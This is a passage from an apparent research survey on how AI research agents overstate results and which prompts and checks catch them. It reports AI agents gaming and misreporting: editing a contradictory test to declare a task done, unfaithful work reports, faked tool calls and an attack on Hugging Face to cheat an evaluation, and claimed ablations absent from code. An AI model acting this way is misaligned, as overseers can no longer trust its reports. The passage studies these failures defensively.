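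Three smaller models trained on another model's traces lost more than 12 points on the hardest test. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to how the models were trained, but their size could also explain it.

Other studies disagree about how much suppressing these words reduces accuracy. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) penalized a similar list and found almost no loss of accuracy on 500 mathematics problems, with about 1,000 fewer tokens per response. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) found a significant loss of accuracy in mathematics. It chose words from points where the model's activations carried the most information about the right answer, so it may have blocked more useful words.

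These bans mostly target hesitation. In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) also include "aha", "oh", "notice" and "good", which are closer to announcements. They tested two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, comparing blocking the words directly with asking the model not to use them. The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, got these results on its first attempt.

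| Test | No ban | Words blocked | Prompt asks for formal language without the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 63.7% | 66.0% | 61.6% |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 38.7% | 41.5% | 32.7% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 91.2% | 89.5% | 87.7% |

Blocking the words raised accuracy on two of these tests, while the prompt lowered it on all three. The prompt helped the smaller model on the first two tests, however, so its effect depends on the model. The researchers cut off every response at 4,096 tokens. If blocking the words makes responses shorter, more of them will finish before the limit, and accuracy can rise without better reasoning.

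Models can still check and revise their work without the banned words, as Yu and colleagues found. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model that couldn't write "wait" still rejected a false solution to an equation and checked the remaining one. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes blocking "wait" only where the model gave it a low probability, because a low-probability "wait" often began a check that merely reaffirmed earlier work. The model could still use other words to introduce the checks it needed.

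A model can also change its wording and keep the same false belief. In the trace about n² + n + 41, a ban on "aha" and "confirms" would rule out the two overconfident sentences, but the model could still write "The formula is prime for n = 0 to 12, so it is prime for every n." A search for excited words would miss this sentence, even though it makes the same overclaim.

A ban could make the problem worse. Many of the blocked words express doubt, and Yoon and colleagues found that removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" from a model's traces made the model overconfident. The suppression studies measured accuracy and length, so they don't show whether unsupported claims became more or less common.

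### Instructions that leave something to check

An instruction to record a particular fact is easier to check than an instruction to "be accurate", because the reader can see when the fact is missing. The four instructions below come from ordinary scientific practice, and the evidence for using them with models is mostly indirect.

**The prompt should ask the agent to state the expected result and the failure threshold before running the experiment.** Without a prediction, no one can tell whether a result is surprising. Setting the threshold in advance also makes it harder to call a poor score a "meaningful signal". The agent should save the prediction to a file before it starts, since it could otherwise write the prediction to fit the result.

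**The prompt should tell the agent to list the ordinary explanations of a surprise first**, such as a bug, test data that leaked into training, a weak baseline or chance. It should also require the agent to test the most likely explanation, because research agents often notice a flaw and don't correct it. The same instructions should apply to surprisingly bad results. Otherwise, the agent may scrutinize only its successes and drop good ideas after one failed run.

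**A prompt can ask the agent to attach the output that supports each claim.** *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined 435 reports and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37%). When users challenged such claims, resolving the problem took another 4.3 user messages and 12.7 minutes of agent time on average. Attaching the output from the start would let users find some of these errors sooner. The output should include the file and experiment names, because agents also attribute real numbers to the wrong file or experiment.

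A prompt can ask the model to report what it did not do, such as files it did not read and baselines it did not run, along with failed runs and the number of attempts. Leaving these out can mislead a reader.

*Truthgate* (2026) included an instruction of this last kind in a small pilot. A 4-billion-parameter model had to repair code whose tests contradicted each other, so it could not honestly pass them all. One version of the prompt said "If the tests cannot all pass, say so" and also forbade the model to edit the tests. The researchers made both changes at once and ran each version only 12 times, so the pilot can't isolate the effect of the sentence. The model also reported its edits without that sentence. With the original prompt, it declared the task done after editing the contradictory test in nine of 12 runs, and it reported the edit in all nine.

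Agents may not keep following these instructions throughout a long run. Trehan and Chopra found that Claude Code repeatedly ignored written instructions about which software to use and returned to older versions, presumably familiar from its training. In response, they gave the agent specific instructions at the stage where it needed them and included a reference to the project's settings in every task prompt. They also told it to verify its code before running it, and later worked with Claude Code to tone down overoptimistic claims in the draft paper. They did not measure how much any of this helped.

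Sometimes the best way to reduce overstatement is to give an instruction that helps the agent finish the work. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate parts of a review, the agents completed more of the reviews, so misleading reports became less common.

### An example prompt

The four instructions fit into a short prompt:

> Before each experiment, record the result you expect and the result that would count as failure. If a result is surprisingly good or bad, list the ordinary explanations and test the most likely one before interpreting the result. In your report, give the file and output that support each claim. End the report with what you did not do, what failed and how many attempts you made.

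In the earlier invented case, an agent tests a new method on 50 examples, gets 46 right and writes "Breakthrough: 92% accuracy, method works." This version adds the assumption that six of those examples were also in the training data. The table shows how the report could change if the agent followed the prompt.

| Part of the report | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | None | "Expected: at least 5 points above the baseline. A smaller gain counts as failure." |
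| Surprise | "Breakthrough: 92% accuracy" | "92% was higher than expected. Six test examples were also in the training data, so I removed them and scored both methods again." |
| Conclusion | "Method works." | "New method: 40 of 44 right. Baseline: 39 of 44 (scores.csv, rows 2 and 3). The gain is 2.3 points, so the method failed the test I set." |
| Not done | Not mentioned | "I ran each method once and used one dataset. With 44 examples, I can't rule out a small real gain." |

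Most of the improvement comes from the extra work of running a baseline and looking for leaked examples. If the agent received the prompt only when it was ready to write, it could still report "46 of 50 right, with no baseline and no check for leaked data". That result would be weaker than one with both checks, but it would no longer be overstated.

The prompt itself is untested. Researchers could give it to half of the agents and test them all on the same mix of planted bugs and real effects as in the proposed experiment on training text. The prompt should reduce false claims of breakthroughs without making agents miss more of the real effects.

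## Which checks catch an overstated result?

Checks for overstated results differ in how much they rely on the agent's own account of its work. A formal proof or an exact calculation relies on it least, followed by a rerun from the raw data, a control experiment and a comparison of the report with the logs. A critic (a second model or a separate session that reads the work) usually relies on it most. The checks that depend least on the agent's account also cover fewer questions, because no calculation can show whether a result is important.

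Suppose an agent builds a spam filter and tests it on 200 messages, half of them spam. It reports an F1 score of 0.5 and calls this "meaningful signal", as one of Goodfire's agents did.

### Proofs and exact calculations

A program can calculate F1 from the saved predictions without reading a word of the report:

F1 = 2 × spam messages flagged / (all messages flagged + all spam messages)

| Filter | Messages flagged | Spam among them | F1 | Accuracy |
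|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's filter | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Coin flip (on average) | 100 | 50 | about 0.50 | 50% |
| Flags every message | 200 | 100 | 0.67 | 50% |
| Very cautious filter | 33 | 33 | 0.50 | 66.5% |

The agent's filter did no better than a coin flip, and a filter that always answered "spam" would have scored higher. But the filter in the last row also has an F1 of 0.50, and it has clearly learned something. All 33 messages it flagged were spam, which would happen less than once in eight billion tries if the messages were picked at random. The checker therefore can't tell from the score alone whether "meaningful signal" is an overclaim, and needs the prediction for each message.

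For mathematics, the equivalent is a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, however confidently the proof is worded. But someone has to translate the proof into the program's language, and a model that does this may repair a faulty step, as a model in OverclaimBench did when it restated a proof. The check would then confirm the theorem even though the original proof was wrong. A person also has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the report.

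### Reruns and repeated trials

A rerun tests whether the code produces the reported number when it starts from the raw data in a clean environment. It can expose numbers that the agent invented, took from another experiment or calculated with an older version of the code. It won't expose a bug, because the same code repeats the same mistake. To find the bug, someone has to write the experiment again independently.

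Goodfire sometimes gives several agents the same open question and treats agreement between them as replication. Such agreement is stronger evidence than a rerun because the agents typically take different approaches, although copies of one model may make the same mistake.

A rerun on the same data won't expose luck either. Suppose the agent tries 20 versions of its filter, none of which works. It counts a version as a success if it classifies at least 112 of the 200 messages correctly, which a guessing filter does about 5% of the time. If the versions succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one false success is:

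1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The agent therefore has a 64% chance of finding a "success" to report. The chance is lower if the versions make similar predictions, because they then tend to succeed or fail together.

Rerunning the winning version on the same 200 messages would give the same lucky score, but on 200 new messages it would have only a 5% chance of passing. The chance that any of the 20 versions passes both tests is 1 − (1 − 0.05²)²⁰, or about 5%. If there are no new messages, the checker can get the same protection by requiring each version to reach a score that guessing reaches only 0.25% of the time (5% divided by 20). To set that threshold, the checker has to know that the agent tried 20 versions.

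### Control experiments

In a control experiment, the checker removes the effect the agent claims to have found and runs everything else as before. For the spam filter, this means shuffling the "spam" and "not spam" labels in the raw file, then training and testing again. If F1 is still about 0.5, the original score is no evidence that the filter learned anything.

Shuffling can also test the best score from 20 versions. The checker shuffles the labels, runs all 20 versions, records the best score and repeats this many times. If the versions are independent, the best of 20 useless filters will typically classify about 113 of the 200 messages correctly, so a real best score of 114 would be unimpressive. This method automatically accounts for similarities between the versions, but it requires retraining all 20 for every shuffle.

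Now suppose the agent reports 100% accuracy. Shuffled labels and a search for test messages in the training data expose different faults:

| Reason for the 100% score | Accuracy with shuffled labels | Search for copied messages |
|---|---|---|
| The code gives the filter the label as an input | Still 100% | Finds nothing |
| The code puts the same rows in the training and test sets, and the filter memorizes them | Still 100% | Finds the copies |
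| The raw file contains duplicate messages, and the filter memorizes them | About 50% | Finds the copies |
| File names such as "spam_017" give away the answer | About 50% | Finds nothing |
| The filter really works | About 50% | Finds nothing |

If accuracy stays at 100% after the labels are shuffled, the code must be leaking the labels, because the messages no longer contain any information about them. A fall to 50% doesn't prove that the original result was sound, because duplicates in the raw file get separate random labels, so memorizing them no longer helps even if it inflated the original score. The checker should therefore also search for duplicates, including near matches, remove the copies, and score the filter again.

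Neither test can distinguish a filter that really works from one relying on file names that reveal the answer. To tell them apart, the checker has to look at which inputs the filter uses, remove the suspicious ones and retrain the filter.

### Why agreement with published findings is a weak test

A checker can also give an agent a problem with a published answer and see whether the agent reaches it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons to distrust this test.

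Their agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1 and did interpretability research, the study of how a model's parts produce its behavior. In one task, a small language model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers told the agent which components of the model were involved, and the agent ran experiments to work out what each one did. A judge model, GPT-5, then compared the agent's explanations with those that human researchers had published for six such tasks.

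The agent's explanations matched the published ones fairly well, but so did the explanations from a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and designed no experiments. The comparison did not take into account that the agent also tested its hypotheses on new sentences, which the simpler system couldn't do.

Some of the agreement may also have come from memory. When the researchers asked Claude about the Mary and John task without giving it experimental results, it listed the components and their published functions. During the analysis, it had not mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the published terms. On another task, it could guess an explanation close to the published one.

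An agent that disagrees with a published study isn't always wrong. One study described a component as attending to the previous word, but in a check on 150 texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

Haklay and colleagues tested whether Claude was using the experimental results at all by mixing them with scrambled versions. If Claude had been reciting from memory, the scrambling would have made little difference. Its accuracy on the Mary and John task fell substantially once more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so it wasn't relying on memory alone. With less scrambling, its accuracy barely changed, either because it relied partly on memory or because it could still make out the pattern.

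Another proposed test needs no published answer. If two components do the same job, swapping their internal weights should hardly change the model's output. The test uses this to score how well the agent has grouped the components by function, on a scale from −1 to 1. On five tasks, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent found some real structure, but on average less than the human researchers did. The test covers only the grouping, so an agent could group components correctly and still describe their function wrongly.

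### The raw-log rule

Trehan and Chopra recommend judging an experiment by its raw logs, statistics and original outputs instead of a model's summary. A program can do this check, or a judge model can be told to use only those files. They adopted this rule after their judging agent relied on optimistic reports. In the spam example, the report mentions one filter, but the logs contain 20 test runs and their predictions.

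The rule applies only to logs that a program writes. Trehan and Chopra also told Claude Code to keep a session log of finished tasks, decisions and changed files, and not to overwrite earlier entries or add future plans. Such a log helps a reader find the evidence, but it is still the model's own account.

A program's log is reliable only if the agent can't tamper with it, so the logging program should run outside the agent's control. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on an evaluation. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

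Trehan and Chopra didn't measure how much the rule helped. They say four projects are too few to judge their remedies, and they didn't test their changes one at a time.

### Linking each claim to its evidence

A long run can produce far more log entries than anyone wants to read. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that records an agent's session from outside and links each claim to the actions and files behind it. A reviewer starts from a sentence in the report and follows the links back to a table, the script that produced it and any test that checked it.

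In one demonstration, an agent added a route-finding function to an existing program and tested it. It checked how similar functions handled missing locations only after the tests had passed, then added a safeguard and a test for it. The agent's final message reported one successful test run. Links showed which test covered each behavior, so a reviewer could see how much the claim of success included.

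A link shows where a number came from, but not whether the number supports the claim made about it. The claim "meaningful signal" would have a valid link to a file containing an F1 of 0.5, and a reviewer would still have to notice that no baseline is linked.

Kim and colleagues copy the session records exactly, but a model decides how to group and link them. They acknowledge that the model can leave out links or get them wrong, so they keep the original records visible. They demonstrate the tool on two sessions but don't measure detection rates, false alarms or cost.

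*Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026) gives error rates for a related method. An agent receives a claim with evidence, decides how the two relate and returns the claim to its author if the evidence is missing, mixed or contradictory. In a test on 2,335 examples from three fact-checking datasets, the agent returned 1,270 of the 1,435 problem claims (88.5%), but also 295 of the 900 supported ones (32.8%).

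That false alarm rate matters most when most claims are sound. If a report contains 100 claims and 10 lack support, a checker with these error rates would flag about 9 of the 10 and about 30 of the other 90. Roughly three in four flags would be false alarms. A checker could do worse on agent reports, because it would have to find the evidence in the agent's logs, whereas Chen and colleagues supplied it.

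Papers, code and results can also become inconsistent when an agent revises them separately. The system in *Beyond the Text* (2026) therefore compares claims with the code and with evidence from running it.

The system in *EviGraph* (2026) starts writing a manuscript only when every remaining claim has a validated chain of evidence leading back through a finding and an experiment. This raised the rate of supported claims by 40.19% over the strongest competing system. But dropping true claims that the system failed to validate can also raise that rate, and the improvement doesn't show how many were lost.

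### Checking evidence during the run

*When Is Enough Not Enough?* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a record of the evidence helps an agent while it is still working. The agents searched the web to answer 215 questions, each with at least three conditions. One question asked which rabbi had worked for both a congregation in Philadelphia and one in Connecticut. An agent found a rabbi who had worked in Connecticut, then treated a mention of him officiating at a wedding as evidence that he had also worked for the Philadelphia congregation. It wrongly gave his name as the answer.

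The researchers had a model keep a ledger of which conditions the search results supported for each candidate answer, and they showed the agent the updated ledger after every step. For comparison, they interrupted another agent up to three times when it was about to answer, each time adding "Wait. Let me check whether we've verified all constraints the answer should satisfy." The table shows the results for agents running on GPT-OSS-120B.

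| Method | Correct answers | Answers with an unverified or refuted condition |
|---|---|---|
| No added check | 39.1% | 76.3% |
| Told to wait and check | 41.3% | 52.9% |
| Running ledger | 50.7% | 49.8% |

The request to check was more neutral than the "Wait, we need to reconsider" that d'Aliberti and Ribeiro used. It greatly reduced the number of answers with an unverified or refuted condition, but accuracy rose only slightly because most of the improvement came from verifying answers that were already correct. The ledger reduced unverified answers only a little further but raised accuracy much more, apparently because the agent could see when a candidate was failing and look for another.

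The ledger helped other agents less. For an agent running on the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, the share of answers with an unverified or refuted condition fell from 62.8% to 57.7%. For Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent trained specifically for long searches, it fell from 52.1% to 51.4%.

The same model kept the ledger for the GPT-OSS-120B agent and later judged which answers were verified, so the improvement could be exaggerated. This is less of a concern for the gain in accuracy, because GPT-5 judged the answers separately. In a human check of 30 runs, the ledger matched the majority verdict every time and had an overall accuracy of 93%. But all 30 runs had fewer than six tool calls, while agents could take up to 100 turns, so the ledger's accuracy on long runs is uncertain.

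The repeated requests to check added about 27 turns to a run on average, whereas the ledger reduced the number of turns. However, a model has to update the ledger after every step. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that this takes extra computation, which the number of turns doesn't include.

### Critics

Goodfire uses several kinds of critic. One reviews the finished experiment for errors and weak methods. Another follows the run and can step in when the agent tries to take a shortcut, before a false result gets into its notes. It could also interrupt legitimate work that isn't finished. A third answers a person's questions during the session. In one such conversation, GPT-5 found an error in Claude Sonnet 4's experiment code. Goodfire doesn't report how often these critics catch faults or raise false alarms.

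A critic's usefulness depends on what it can see. A good critic given only the sentence "F1 of 0.5, meaningful signal" could ask what share of the messages was spam and how a coin flip would score, but it would need the logs to discover the other 19 versions of the filter.

A critic that reads the agent's confident interpretation may adopt it too. Smyth and colleagues cite two relevant findings. Tom Hosking and colleagues found that assertive wording made answers seem more factual without making them more so, and Wen and colleagues found that preference training can improve a model's ability to convince evaluators more than it improves its correctness. Model judges may also be vulnerable, since the judge in *OPD Before RL* could give high scores to responses that merely claimed to meet its criteria.

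Critics can also disagree widely about the same text. Three AI reviewers and a human expert assessed the paper from Trehan and Chopra's successful project. One AI reviewer rated it a strong accept and identified no significant weaknesses. The other two AI reviewers and the human gave it borderline scores and pointed to its limited scope. This is only one paper, and the disagreement doesn't show that confident wording influenced any of the reviewers.

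As a precaution, the critic can judge the code and raw results before it sees the report. OverclaimBench partly does this. Its judge never sees the agent's transcript, so the running commentary in it can't sway the judge, although the final message still could.

A critic can also run its own experiments. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan describes MechEvalAgent, which checks whether an interpretability agent followed its plan, whether another agent can reproduce the results and whether the findings hold in new cases. Some agents it examined claimed to have removed parts of a model to test their importance, but their code contained no such test. Bai, who works with Tan on the project, points out that human peer reviewers also tend to judge a paper by its story even when they have the code.

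Tan admits that the team doesn't know how to evaluate MechEvalAgent itself. One way to test any critic would be to take a set of experiments, plant bugs in half of them, and write two reports on every experiment, one neutral and one enthusiastic. Some critics would receive the neutral report, some the enthusiastic one, and some only the code and results. If the critics with the enthusiastic report missed more bugs than those with the neutral one, the wording must have swayed them. The experiments without bugs would show how often each group raised false alarms.
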